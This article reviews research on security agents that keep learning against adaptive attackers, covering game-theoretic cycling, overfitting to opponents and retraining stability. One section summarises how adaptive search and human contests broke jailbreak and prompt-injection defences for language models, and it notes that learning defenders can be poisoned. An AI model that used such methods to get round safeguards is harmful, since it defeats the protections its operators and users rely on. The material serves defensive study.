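# Security agents that keep learning against adaptive opponents: stability and overfitting

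## What a self-adapting security agent is and how adaptation can go wrong

A security agent is software that chooses defensive or offensive actions in a computer system by itself. The term covers anything from a detector that blocks suspicious network traffic to a language model that reads logs and operates an administrator's tools. The defender in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), an agent of the second kind, periodically checks system logs and network traffic. When it finds signs of an intrusion, such as repeated failed logins or a port scan, a language model selects the response: add a firewall rule, kill a process, change credentials, isolate a machine, or set up a decoy service. Offensive agents look for ways to break into a system, often for people who want to test its defences.

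An agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action from what it observes, written as a function π(a | o) that gives the probability of action a after observation o. Many security agents learn their policies by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which the program acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts the policy to collect more reward over time. Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026) describe the usual setup in *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, which draws on a November 2025 workshop of 25 specialists. The defender works in a simulated network and sees only part of it, perhaps one bit per machine to mark a detected compromise. A designer might set the reward at −2 when a machine is compromised, −1 when the defender restores a machine to a safe state, and +0.1 when it takes no action. The defender's environment is everything outside it,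 including the attacker, and these simulators have mostly used attackers with fixed strategies.

Attackers change their methods, so some operators let their agents keep changing after deployment. Continual learning means updating a system on a stream of new experience while trying to keep what it learned before. Online adaptation is a broader term for any change in an agent's behaviour during operation, whether it comes from changes to its weights (the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts), its stored memory, or its choice among fixed policies. Some of the changes these agents must handle are harmless, such as a shift in a firm's traffic after it installs new software. Adversarial drift is change that opponents cause by reacting to the agent.

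Suppose a firm has two servers, one for files and one for payroll, and a defender that can inspect only one closely at a time. It catches 90% of intrusions on the server it is inspecting and 20% on the other. At first it divides its time evenly, so an intruder on either server faces a 55% chance of detection. Last week every attack hit the file server, and the defender learned to inspect only that server. Its chance of catching an intruder next week is now 90% if the attacker returns to the file server, but only 20% if the attacker switches to payroll.

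### What changes, and how fast

Retraining the weights is the most thorough way to adapt. In *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees*, Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos (2026) start with defenders from a simulated office network and give the attacker two new moves. One floods a machine's services, and the other is a stealthy break-in that routine monitoring detects 10% of the time, compared with 95% for the ordinary version. Since nobody knows in advance how best to use these moves, the researchers first train an attacker to exploit them and then retrain the defender against it. The defender's weights don't change between retrainings.

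An agent can also change while its weights stay frozen. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) defines a language-model agent's policy as depending on the underlying model and its context, meaning the instructions and memory that the model reads before it acts. Rewriting the memory therefore changes the policy. *Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built on this principle. After each task, a language model acting as judge reads the full record of what the agent did. If the judge finds harm, the system writes a rule that states when the danger arises, what signs to check for and how to respond, and stores it in a library. Before the next task, the system retrieves a few relevant rules and adds them to the agent's instructions, so the agent changes between incidents.

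The lightest kind of adaptation changes neither weights nor memory and only selects among existing policies. In *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning*, Foley and Highnam (2024) describe the winning entry in the first CAGE Challenge, a 2021 contest in defending a simulated network. Foley, Highnam and their co-workers trained two specialist agents, each against a single opponent, and then a controller that chooses which specialist acts at each time step, so all the adaptation happens within one attack. The agent in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents* (2024) also checks at each step whether to switch its defence strategy, and its designers added a monitor that alerts human experts when it behaves unexpectedly.

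Products that change only when the vendor ships a new version are among the slowest to adapt. For example, an installed copy of Llama Guard, Meta's model for screening a language model's inputs and outputs, stays the same until a successor replaces it. Le and colleagues note that such guard models are expensive to update each time a new family of attacks appears.

*A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes only between adaptation during a task and adaptation carried over to later tasks. The finer division by speed matters in security because the speed of an update determines how much evidence supports it and how long an attacker can exploit a weakness before the agent corrects it. The firm's defender could switch to its file-server routine within minutes of a single alarm, write the rule "inspect the file server first" after the incident, or wait for a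 monthly retraining on logs in which nearly every attack is on the file server. Gao and colleagues call agents "self-evolving" only if their updates persist. A controller that switches policies during an attack and starts afresh with the next one would fall outside their definition, though it counts as online adaptation.

### Why fixed defences fail

The plainest argument for adapting is how fixed defences fare against attackers who adapt. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences for language models with methods tuned to each one. The defences address jailbreaks, in which the user tries to talk the model into something its makers forbid, and prompt injections, in which a third party hides instructions in material that the model reads while working for someone else, such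 as a calendar entry. The measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal, although what counts as an attempt varies.

The 12 defences fall into four types. Some add wording to the model's instructions, some train the model on examples of attacks, some place a separate filter around it, and some rely on a hidden check that the attacker supposedly cannot anticipate. All the attacks run the same loop: propose an input, score the result, select the promising candidates, and update. The researchers ran this loop using gradient calculations, reinforcement learning, an evolutionary search in which a language model suggests the variations, and people. For the human attacks, more than 500 participants entered an online contest with $20,000 in prizes.

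Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most defences, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. MetaSecAlign, a model fine-tuned to resist injections, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on a standard set of prewritten attacks, but the adaptive search reached 96%. Against two defences based on wording, the rate rose from as low as 1% to above 95%. PIGuard was the most resistant of the filters, with a rate of 71%. Against MELON, which runs the model twice and compares the actions, the search succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about the mechanism and 95% when the attacker had a description of it.

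These percentages depend on how success is counted. In the search experiments, a scenario counted as broken if any of up to 800 tries succeeded. The human contest counted every submission, and only 0.4% of submissions worked against MELON with one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Yet on the 29 scenarios where people and the search could be compared, the participants together broke all of them, while the search broke 69%. Fixed defences therefore fail mostly because attackers keep trying. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model, the median number of tries before the search's first success was between 14 and 46, depending on the defence and excluding scenarios it never broke. A defence that adapts during an attack would have to learn something useful within that many tries.

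The study has gaps. Attacks on GPT-5 Mini succeeded less often, between 47% and 81% of the time with the various defences in place and 75% with none, though Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would raise these rates. They left out designs that fix the sequence of actions before the model reads any untrusted text, because such designs would block most of the chosen attacks, but these designs suit only a limited range of tasks. None of the 12 defences learned while under attack, so the finding that fixed defences lose to a patient opponent is well supported, but the experiments did not test whether defences that adapt would win.

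Le and colleagues found much the same when they tested fewer defences. An attack program that refines its requests over several turns of conversation succeeded on 50% of harmful requests against an undefended agent, and still on 39.9% against one protected by Llama Guard 3.

Nasr and colleagues compare the failure of defences trained on past attacks with the history of image classifiers, where training on ready-made attacks never gave much protection. Training that generated new attacks as the classifiers learned did protect them against the kinds of attack it covered. This is one reason to use self-play, in which attacker and defender both learn by playing against each other, and opponent pools, which are stored sets of opponent policies from which training partners are drawn. Both methods keep changing what the defender trains on. A defender that learns in operation also gives attackers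 a new target, because they can try to poison it by feeding it inputs chosen to make its own updates harm it.

### Three meanings of stability

Writers on adaptive defence use "stable" for at least three different properties, and an agent can have one without the others.

Stability sometimes means that the learning process settles: after enough training, the policy stops changing much. McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 66 papers that apply deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks, to security. In 28 of them they found no demonstration that the policy had settled before training stopped, and in another 19 only a partial one. Some of those policies may have settled without the papers showing it. The group's own trials show how easily training can stop too early. They trained 20 defenders under each of four settings in a small simulated network, and under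 two of them the scores were still climbing after 2.5 million steps. The simulated attackers in those trials followed fixed scripts. If the opponent also learns, the best policy against it keeps changing, and the two sides may keep cycling through strategies without settling.

In continual learning, stability means retaining old abilities. Gao and colleagues describe the field's aim as balancing stability with plasticity, the capacity to learn new things. Stability fails when training on new material causes the loss of earlier abilities, which is called catastrophic forgetting. The firm's defender has stopped checking the payroll server, but it could start again tomorrow. If retraining on last week's logs also weakens its ability to recognise a payroll intrusion, checking the server again will no longer bring detection back to 90%. Written rules do not degrade in this way, although an agent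 that retrieves only a few rules per task may fail to retrieve the one it needs.

An operator is likely to ask something more practical, namely whether the protected system keeps working after the update. The usual measure is benign utility, how well the defended system still does its legitimate work. McFadden and colleagues give the example of a network defender that, because of a badly chosen reward, locks every account: it scores well and is worthless. Le and colleagues make the same point about language models, where refusing every request brings attack success to zero and usefulness with it. They therefore treat utility as a constraint. Their system should minimise the average number of successful attacks, subject to

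average utility ≥ (1 − δ) U₀,

where U₀ is the utility of the undefended agent when nobody attacks it and δ is the largest relative loss that the operator will accept.

Attack figures alone don't show how much legitimate work a defence disrupts. The firm's defender, for example, could have a flawless record on the file server if it disconnected it. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed about 74% of a set of office tasks with no defence and about 39% with either of two filters, PIGuard or Protect AI, in front of it. PIGuard did relatively well against attackers, but nearly half the useful work was lost. *Gandalf the Red*, which draws on 279,000 attack prompts from an online game, argues that evaluations generally overlook the burden a strict defence puts on legitimate users. Designers of simulated networks try to account for this burden. Potteiger and colleagues penalise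 the defender each time it restores a machine, since restoring interrupts whoever was using it, and Hicks and colleagues warn that a simulator without ordinary users can produce defenders that stop attacks but also disrupt normal traffic.

### Overfitting to an opponent

A model overfits in the ordinary sense when it fits the peculiarities of its training examples and does worse on new ones. Ramamurthy and Dhir (2025) observe in *General Autonomous Cybersecurity Defense* that defensive agents trained on an unchanging network overfit to its layout and generalize poorly to others.

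Opponent overfitting occurs when an agent improves against the opponents it met in training at the expense of its performance against others. In ordinary machine learning, we want to know a policy π's average score u(π, x) over cases x drawn from a distribution D that does not depend on π. In security, the cases come from a distribution D(π) that does depend on the policy, because an opponent can watch it at work before choosing them.

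In the two-server example, suppose that next week 90% of attacks again go to the file server and 10% to payroll, whatever the defender does. A defender that watches the file server full time then catches 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 20% = 83% of them, up from 55% before it learned anything. But an attacker who notices where the defender is looking will attack payroll instead and face only a 20% chance of detection. More data of the same kind, the usual remedy for overfitting, would not help, because another month of logs from last week's attacker would only reinforce the defender's choice. Nasr and colleagues similarly argue that a model overfitted to known cases still has some value in most applications, but that real attacks will fall outside whatever collection the defence learned from.

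The defender learned correctly, because watching the file server is its best response to last week's attacker. A best response is the policy that earns the most against a given opponent policy. Game theorists contrast this with an equilibrium, a pair of policies in which neither side can gain by changing only its own. They measure how dangerous a policy is by its exploitability, which is how much worse than the equilibrium value it does against its worst-case opponent.

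Foley and Highnam measured the performance of two specialist agents. One was trained against an attacker that has a map of the network and goes straight for the critical server, and the other was trained against an attacker that has to explore the network. Scores are penalties, so closer to zero is better.

| Defender | Against the direct attacker | Against the exploring attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist for the direct attacker | −10.80 | −61.05 |
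| Specialist for the exploring attacker | −38.52 | −7.06 |
| Controller choosing between them | −11.01 | −5.84 |

Each specialist does several times worse against the attacker it was not trained on. This shows that the specialists are narrow, but not that they lost any ability by specialising. Showing that would also require the same defenders' scores from earlier in training, which Foley and Highnam do not give. The controller seems to solve this problem, and designs of its type also did best in the second CAGE Challenge, according to the organisers' review by Kiely, Bowman and colleagues (2023), *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment*. But Foley and Highnam trained their controller on the same two attackers that they tested it on, and the only other opponent in the contest did nothing. It remained unclear how the controller would do against a third active attacker, or against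 one that had studied when it switches.

### What each kind of evidence can answer

No single method covers all of this. A simulator lets an experimenter change the attacker while holding everything else constant, but an agent may learn quirks of the simulator and then, as Hicks and colleagues caution, behave unpredictably in a real network. Archives of old malware contain attacks that people really used, in chronological order, but the malware writers were not reacting to the detector under study. Records from deployed systems include real opponents and users but seldom a comparison group.

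| Kind of evidence | The question it can answer |
|---|---|
| Theory | What must happen, or can happen, between two learners if the stated assumptions hold? |
| Simulated networks | Does a defender that learned against some attackers hold up against others? |
| Dated malware and traffic data | How quickly does a detector lose accuracy on later attacks, and how much does updating restore? |
| Experiments with language models | Can an attacker that adjusts to a particular model or defence get through on a given budget? |
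| Attacks on the learning process | Can someone who controls part of the input turn an agent's updates against it? |
| Deployed systems | What happened when real attackers and users met an agent that was changing? |

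## Why two sides that keep learning may never settle

So far, the two-server firm's attacker has either kept a habit or switched once. If both sides keep learning, every improvement by one changes what the other should do. In a simplified version of the firm's game, the defender watches either the file server or the payroll server, and the attacker strikes one of them. The defender scores +1 if it was watching the server that was struck and −1 otherwise. The attacker's score is the opposite, which makes the game zero-sum.

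Let the defender watch the file server with probability ½ + u, and let the attacker strike it with probability ½ + v, so that u and v measure each side's distance from an even split. Their choices match with probability (½ + u)(½ + v) + (½ − u)(½ − v), which simplifies to ½ + 2uv. The defender's average score is therefore

(½ + 2uv) − (½ − 2uv) = 4uv.

The equilibrium is u = v = 0. A defender that watches both servers equally scores 0 whatever the attacker does. If the defender watches one server more, an attacker that always strikes the other reduces the defender's score to −2|u|, so the defender's exploitability is 2|u|.

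### A spiral made of sensible steps

Now let each side learn by gradient steps, the basic move of most machine learning: work out how the score changes as the policy changes, then shift the policy a little in the profitable direction. The defender's score changes by 4v per unit of u. It also changes by 4u per unit of v, and the attacker wants it to fall. If both sides move at once with step size h,

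new u = u + 4hv

new v = v − 4hu.

When we square these and add them, the cross terms cancel, leaving

(new u)² + (new v)² = (1 + 16h²)(u² + v²).

With h = 0.05, the squared distance from equilibrium grows by 4% a round, so the distance doubles in about 35 rounds. Suppose the defender starts by watching the file server 60% of the time and the attacker splits its attacks evenly between the file server and payroll. The attacker shifts towards payroll and the defender follows, then the attacker shifts back to the file server and the defender follows. Each cycle takes about 32 rounds. In under 90 rounds, one of them is choosing the same server every time.

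Smaller steps only delay this growth. At h = 0.005, the distance doubles in about 3,500 rounds. Taking turns helps more. If the attacker waits to see the defender's new policy before adjusting its own, the growth cancels out over a full cycle, and the two sides circle the equilibrium without getting closer to it.

This behaviour also occurs beyond the two-server game. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) studies a large family of learning rules in continuous time, the limit of ever smaller steps. Each learner plays the mix of actions with the best total payoff so far, minus a penalty (the regulariser) that usually discourages it from putting everything on one action. In a zero-sum game whose equilibrium uses every action, almost every path repeatedly returns arbitrarily close to its starting point, even if the two sides use different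 penalties. The proof tracks accumulated payoff differences. Measured this way, the motion preserves volume, so a cloud of starting points can't shrink to a single point. A certain quantity also stays constant along each path, which keeps the path bounded. In the two-server game with gradient learning, that quantity amounts to u² + v², and the path is a circle. Such learners can converge only if the game has a unique equilibrium in which each side sticks to one action, so they can't converge in any game where the defender needs to be unpredictable.

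When both sides learn in steps of a fixed size, their policies spiral away from the equilibrium instead of circling it. Bailey and Piliouras (2019), in *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games*, proved that in two-action games with a unique, fully mixed equilibrium, at least one side is always playing a single action with certainty after some round. Their learners act on running totals of past payoffs. Each lap of the spiral pushes these totals further out, so they take longer to reverse, and neither side changes its policy for longer and longer stretches. A defender that learned this way would leave one server unwatched for increasingly long periods.

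Bailey and Piliouras also proved that the average of the policies over time converges to the equilibrium. A firm that checked its defender's record at the end of the year would find that the defender had split its attention almost evenly, although on most days an attacker who knew the current policy could have broken in. To benefit from the average, the firm would have to save the old policies and draw one at random each day, similar to how opponent pools use stored policies in training. Doing so is awkward with large neural networks, which *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (2026) gives as one reason for studying last-iterate convergence, in which the current policy itself settles.

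### Damping the cycle

One way to get there is to take optimistic steps. The learner follows twice the current gradient minus the previous one, which amounts to guessing that the opponent will keep moving as it just did. In the two-server game with h = 0.05, this turns the outward spiral inward, and the distance from equilibrium shrinks by about 2% a round, halving in about 33 rounds. *Training GANs with Optimism* (2017), written for image generators that train against a critic, proved that optimistic steps converge in games of this form where plain gradient steps diverge. *Optimistic Gradient Descent Ascent in Zero-Sum and General-Sum Bilinear Games* (De Montbrun and Renault, 2022) extended the result to every payoff matrix and worked out which step sizes allow it. Both results are for games in which the players' moves, unlike probabilities, have no upper or lower limits.

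These guarantees require both sides to take optimistic steps, but an operator controls only one side. If only the defender takes them in the two-server game, the distance still grows by just under 0.1% a round.

Regularisation can do better if the penalty is added to the payoffs. A penalty inside the learning rule doesn't stop the cycling, as Mertikopoulos and colleagues showed. Suppose the defender's score is reduced by u² when it strays from an even split, so that it becomes 4uv − u², and the attacker's score stays the same. With h = 0.05, the distance now falls by about 3% a round, averaged over a lap, although only the defender has changed. However, the penalty can move the resting point. If payroll were worth more than the files, the equilibrium would no longer be an even split, and the penalty would make the pair settle away from that equilibrium.

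How fast a policy can settle also depends on what each side sees. So far, both sides have known the gradient exactly. Under bandit feedback, each side sees only the payoff of the action it took. This is harder because a learner has to estimate what its other actions would have earned while the opponent's policy keeps changing, as *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) explains. *The Harder Path* (2026) examines how fast the current policy can converge when the sides also cannot see each other's actions. The table gives the best rates for the error remaining after t rounds, as reported in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence*, without constant factors.

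| What settles, and what each side sees | Remaining error | Extra rounds needed for a tenth of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Average policy; own payoff only | t^(−1/2) | 100 times as many |
| Current policy, in expectation; own payoff only | t^(−1/3) | 1,000 times as many |
| Current policy, with high probability; own payoff only | t^(−1/4) | 10,000 times as many |
| Current policy, with high probability; own payoff and opponent's actions | t^(−1/2) | 100 times as many |

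When a learner can see its opponent's actions, its current policy therefore settles as fast as its average policy. Good logging and forensics might bring a defender closer to the conditions in the last row, but only for the attacks it notices.

### Retraining on data the last model shaped

Operators of malware and intrusion detectors usually retrain them every so often on recent data. The attackers in that data have already reacted to the previous version. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, analysed this loop for predictions in general. Write θ for the model's parameters and D(θ) for the data that arrives while the model is in use. Retraining picks the next model by

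θₜ₊₁ = the θ with the lowest average loss on data from D(θₜ).

A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it provokes returns the same model.

Three quantities decide whether retraining gets there. The sensitivity ε is the most that the data can shift per unit of change in the model. The strong convexity γ is the least curvature of the loss, meaning how sharply the loss rises as the model leaves its best setting. The smoothness β caps how fast the slope of the loss can change as the model or the data change. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a unique stable model if

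ε < γ / β.

Each retraining then multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, which is below 1.

A toy detector with a single parameter shows the two regimes. It predicts the hour at which attacks will come, counted from midnight, and guards that hour most closely. The attackers notice and move to 1 + e × (current prediction), where a negative e means that they shift away from a later prediction. Retraining sets the next prediction to the hour they chose:

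next = 1 + e × current.

For a squared-error loss, γ equals β, so the condition is that e lies between −1 and 1. Starting from 0 with e = −0.5, the predictions run 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.625 and settle at 0.67, or about 12:40 a.m. With e = −1.2, they run 1, −0.2, 1.24, −0.49 and the swings keep growing. Both detectors fit their latest data perfectly at every retraining.

The condition is tight, since Perdomo and colleagues constructed a failure for each assumption they removed. Without strong convexity, retraining can flip between 1 and −1 forever, no matter how weakly the data respond to the model, though they show that adding a quadratic penalty to the loss restores convergence to a nearly optimal model. In another example, the data jump because the outcome is 0 when the model's parameter is at least ½ and 1 otherwise. Retraining then produces 1, 0, 1, 0 endlessly, much like the chase between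 two servers with an attacker who switches outright. Such jumps are likely in security because many products block whatever scores above a cutoff and pass the rest, so a small change in the model can suddenly make an attack method useless.

Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, found a way to handle the jumps. If the learner in the 1, 0, 1, 0 example retrains on all the data collected so far instead of only the latest batch, its parameter approaches ½. More generally, they show that if a learning algorithm's average regret (how much worse it did than the best single choice in hindsight) goes to zero, drawing at random from all the models it has produced is stable. This result requires no assumption about how the data respond. A single stable model may not exist, and even when one does, finding it can be as hard as problems with no known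 efficient method.

Both papers define stability relative to the data that results from deploying the models. A stable detector is the best one for the attacks it provokes, but a different detector might have provoked milder ones. Perdomo and colleagues also assume that D never changes, so deploying the same model twice must result in the same data. An attacker who learns a new trick between the two deployments breaks that assumption.

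### Regret against an opponent that reacts

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) pointed out in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* that ordinary regret loses its meaning once the opponent reacts to the learner. Ordinary regret compares the learner's losses with the losses another action would have brought on each day, but leaves everything before that day unchanged. The comparison therefore assumes that the opponent would still respond to the learner's real history, even if the learner had been playing the other action all along.

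Suppose an attacker floods the firm's network on any day after the defender has isolated the file server, and otherwise leaves the firm alone. Each flood causes a loss of 1, whatever the defender does that day. A defender that isolates the server every day for 100 days loses 99. Its regret is zero, because any other action on each of those days would have led to the same loss that day. If it had never isolated the server, it would have lost nothing.

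Policy regret corrects the comparison by letting the opponent react to the alternative as well. If fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) is the loss on day t after the actions x₁ to xₜ, then

policy regret = Σ fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) − min over y of Σ fₜ(y, …, y).

In the flooding example it is 99.

No learner can keep policy regret low against every opponent. Arora and colleagues prove this with an adversary that looks only at the learner's first action and, if that action was wrong, imposes the maximum loss forever. An intruder who gains a permanent foothold on the first day comes close to this adversary. Arora and colleagues also describe an opponent that copies the calculations of EXP3, a standard bandit algorithm, and sets the loss for each action equal to the probability that EXP3 will choose it. EXP3 ends up choosing at random and losing steadily, while any fixed action would have lost little. An attacker who knows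 a defender's update rule could try the same approach.

Their positive result requires an opponent whose memory is limited to the learner's last m actions. The learner divides time into batches longer than m, repeats one action throughout each batch, and updates once at the end using the average loss. The opponent's reaction to the previous action affects only the first m rounds of a batch, so the average mostly measures the loss from the current action after the opponent has adjusted to it. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) describes the same remedy and stresses that the batch must be longer than the opponent's memory.

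This means updating less often. For an algorithm whose ordinary regret grows like √T over T rounds, the best batch length grows like the cube root of T, and policy regret grows like T^(2/3). Leaving out constants, a million rounds would mean 10,000 updates, one per batch of 100 rounds. But Nasr and colleagues' automated attacks often broke a fixed defence within a few dozen tries, so a defender that stays fixed long enough to measure the opponent's reaction may also give the opponent enough time to break it.

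### When one side wins every time

Learning can also stall because the sides are too unequal. Researchers who evolve competing populations of programs call this disengagement, and *Substitution of the Fittest* (2021) demonstrates it with "hosts" and "parasites" that are strings of zeros and ones. The string with more ones wins a contest, winners reproduce, and random mutation favours ones in the parasites and zeros in the hosts. While each side wins some contests, selection favours more ones in both. Once every parasite beats every host, all hosts score 0 and all parasites score 1, so selection has no differences to act on. Mutation alone then moves the parasites to 75 ones and the hosts to 25, and the two populations never re-engage by chance.

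If the attacker gets in whatever the defender does, every defensive action earns the same score, the gradient is zero, and training stops improving the defender's policy. The attacker stops learning too, because everything it tries already wins. The flat scores may look like convergence even though neither side is learning. Keeping some weaker opponents in the training pool can restore the learning signal.

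### Security games that converge, and what they assume

In some recent theoretical security games, learning does settle. In *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), the two sides choose how much to spend on effort, and the chance of a breach depends on both choices. The defender loses V in a breach and the attacker gains B. Both pay for their effort, and the attacker also pays a fixed cost to attack at all. Because effort costs money, neither side's best response can exceed a certain amount. The paper proves that the two sides' spending cannot cycle and always ends at a single equilibrium. Simulations in which each side moved 15% of the way towards its best response per period gave the same result.

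The model behaves differently from the two-server game because its sides choose how much to spend rather than which server to watch or attack. Spending more makes a defender harder to attack everywhere, whereas watching the file server makes payroll easier to attack. The model may therefore be a fair guide to how security budgets settle, but it has little bearing on whether tactics do.

*Optimal Honeypot Ratio and Convergent Fictitious-Play Learning in Signaling Games* (2025) studies a defender who mixes decoy machines with real ones and an attacker who uses the machines' signals to try to tell them apart. Both learn by fictitious play, in which each side makes its best response to the frequencies of the other's past actions. In simulation, play converges after the defender fixes the share of decoys, at about 29% in one case. The defender has to set that share slightly away from a boundary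 where two equilibria meet, or play might not converge fully to the intended one. The strategies that converge are frequencies of past play, like the averages in Bailey and Piliouras's theorem.

In other models, the two sides may or may not settle. *Co-evolutionary Dynamics of Attack and Defence in Cybersecurity* (2025) describes populations of attackers and defenders with replicator equations, under which strategies that do better than average spread. Mertikopoulos and colleagues' theorem covers these equations, so the mix of strategies would cycle in a zero-sum game with a fully mixed equilibrium. *Sensor Scheduling in Intrusion Detection Games with Uncertain Payoffs* (2025) notes that convergence is guaranteed for special classes such as two-by-two games, but warns that learning may fail to converge in general zero-sum games.

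Real networks break several of the assumptions behind both the convergence proofs and the cycling proofs:

- The game is rarely zero-sum. A thief wants money, and the firm also pays for downtime that earns the thief nothing. Schroeder, Huang and colleagues, in *Fixed Points in Cyber Space*, argue that even the resting points between attackers and network detectors are general-sum games.
- A defender does not learn its own payoff each round. It may discover a missed intrusion months later or never, so it has less to go on than bandit feedback.
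- The game changes as the firm installs software and researchers find new vulnerabilities, which moves any equilibrium before the players reach it.
- A defender faces many attackers, who come and go and need not follow any one learning rule.

The cycling results suggest that convergence cannot be assumed without a reason to expect it, but they do not imply that a given firm's defender will cycle.

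### Conjectural online learning

*Automated Security Response through Online Learning with Adaptive Conjectures* (Hammar, Li and colleagues, 2024) drops two of the usual assumptions, that the players know the game and that it stays the same. Its motivating case is NotPetya, malware that spread worldwide in 2017. Its purpose was destruction, but responders first took it for ransomware, which delayed effective responses.

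In the game, an attacker tries to compromise a firm's servers one after another. At each step the defender either waits or restores the servers to a safe state, which interrupts service to the firm's clients. The defender sees only a weighted count of alerts from an intrusion detection system, while the attacker sees everything, including the defender's past actions. The defender assigns probabilities, called conjectures, to candidate models of the network and to how many steps ahead the attacker plans.

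At every step the defender reads the new alerts and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. It then draws one candidate of each kind, works out what such an attacker would do, and revises its estimate of how many servers the attacker holds. Next it uses a planning method called rollout, in which it simulates its own options a few steps ahead, assuming it will return to a default strategy afterwards, and takes the first action of the plan with the lowest loss. The attacker learns in a similar way.

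Hammar and colleagues prove that the conjectures concentrate over time on the candidates that best fit the observations, even if none of those candidates is true. For conjectures about the network, the proof assumes that the network stays fixed and that whatever the defender sees is always possible under some candidate. They don't prove that the strategies converge. If the strategies do converge, they reach a Berk-Nash equilibrium, in which each side plays its best strategy given its planning horizon and its best-fitting, possibly mistaken, conjectures.

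They also bound how far rollout can fall short of the best reply to the opponent's conjectured strategy. The bound is the default strategy's shortfall multiplied by 2γ^ℓ/(1 − γ), where ℓ is the number of lookahead steps and γ is here the discount factor, the weight on the next step's costs relative to this step's. It applies only if the conjectures predict the game correctly over those ℓ steps. With γ = 0.9, the multiplier is below 1 only when ℓ is at least 29, and computing time grows exponentially with ℓ.

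The experiments are more encouraging than the bound. When both players in the simulated game repeatedly learned best responses to each other, their strategies cycled and the defender's expected cost oscillated. Under conjectural learning, the cost was much steadier. With two candidates to consider, the defender identified the attacker's planning horizon after 5 steps. It identified the number of clients after 18 steps when that number stayed fixed, but its conjecture never settled when the number changed at every step. More candidates also slowed convergence, from about 7 minutes with two candidates to more than three hours in the largest setting.

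Hammar and colleagues then ran the method on a virtual copy of a 64-server network and compared it with Snort, a widely used rule-based detection system. Snort stopped much of the attack traffic when set to block medium-priority alerts, and left most clients unaffected when set to block only high-priority ones. Conjectural learning did well at both stopping attacks and leaving clients unaffected, and it adjusted when the pattern of alerts changed halfway through. Because the attacker attacked at every step regardless of the defence, the method was adjusting to new alert statistics rather than to an opponent that learns.

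## Why the best reply to the current opponent is fragile

Cycling needs two learners, but a defender can overfit to an opponent while learning alone. To express its exploitability as a formula, write u(π, σ) for the defender's average score when it follows policy π and the attacker follows σ, and v for the score that an equilibrium policy guarantees. Then

exploitability(π) = v − min over σ of u(π, σ).

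The minimum runs over every policy the attacker could use, including ones nobody has tried, so outside small games an operator can rarely calculate it. A cruder measure needs only a collection of opponents, split into a set T for training and a set H held back for testing:

overfitting gap(π) = average of u(π, σ) over T − average of u(π, σ) over H.

A large gap may only mean that the held-out opponents are stronger. The operator can check this by calculating the same gap for a policy that trained against neither set.

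In the two-server game, a defender that shifts its defence towards the attacker's favourite server gains in direct proportion to how exploitable it becomes. With a third option, the ratio of gain to exploitability varies.

### Three routes into the firm

Suppose attackers reach the firm through phishing emails, stolen passwords or a supplier's software, and the defender can guard only one route closely at a time. The defender scores +1 for stopping an attack at once, 0 for catching it late and −1 for missing it. The scores follow the pattern of rock-paper-scissors.

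| Posture | Email attack | Password attack | Supplier attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard email | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Guard passwords | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Guard supplier software | 0 | −1 | +1 |

At equilibrium, the defender guards each of the three routes a third of the time and scores 0 against any attacker. The current attacker uses email half the time and each of the other two routes a quarter of the time. The best response is to always guard email, which earns ½ − ¼ = 0.25 per attack. Here are four policies the defender might choose.

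| Policy | Score against the current attacker | Worst score | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always guard email | 0.25 | −1 (supplier) | 1 |
| Guard email a third of the time, otherwise split evenly | 0.083 | −0.33 (supplier) | 0.33 |
| Guard email two thirds of the time, supplier software one third | 0.167 | −0.33 (password or supplier) | 0.33 |

The last two policies carry the same risk, but the last earns twice as much. The other mixes the best response with even play. That leaves one weak spot, the supplier route, and spends time guarding passwords, which loses 0.25 per attack against this attacker. The last policy never guards passwords and uses that time to cover the supplier route, so it is equally weak on two routes.

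The same table implies that the best available score at exploitability e is e/2 up to e = 1/3, and (1 + e)/8 from there to e = 1. Raising e from 0 to 1/3 therefore achieves two thirds of the total gain, and each further unit of exploitability adds only a quarter as much as it did before that point.

### Restricted Nash response

*Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) presents a general method for looking for policies that exploit an opponent while giving up little worst-case performance. The method starts with a model of the opponent, estimated from its past play, and a number p between 0 and 1. It then alters the game so that a hidden random draw before each round forces the opponent to follow the model with probability p and otherwise lets it play whatever hurts the defender most. The defender's policy in an equilibrium of this altered game is called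 the restricted Nash response. Setting p = 0 gives an ordinary equilibrium policy, and p = 1 gives the best response to the model.

In the firm's game, the restricted Nash response changes in jumps as p rises. Below p = 2/3, the freely chosen attacks can cancel out the lean towards email, so the response is the even split. Between 2/3 and 8/9, it is the policy in the last row of the table, and above 8/9 it is to guard email all the time. The diluted best response never appears because, by Johanson and colleagues' theorem, a restricted Nash response earns the most against the model among all policies that are no more exploitable than it is.

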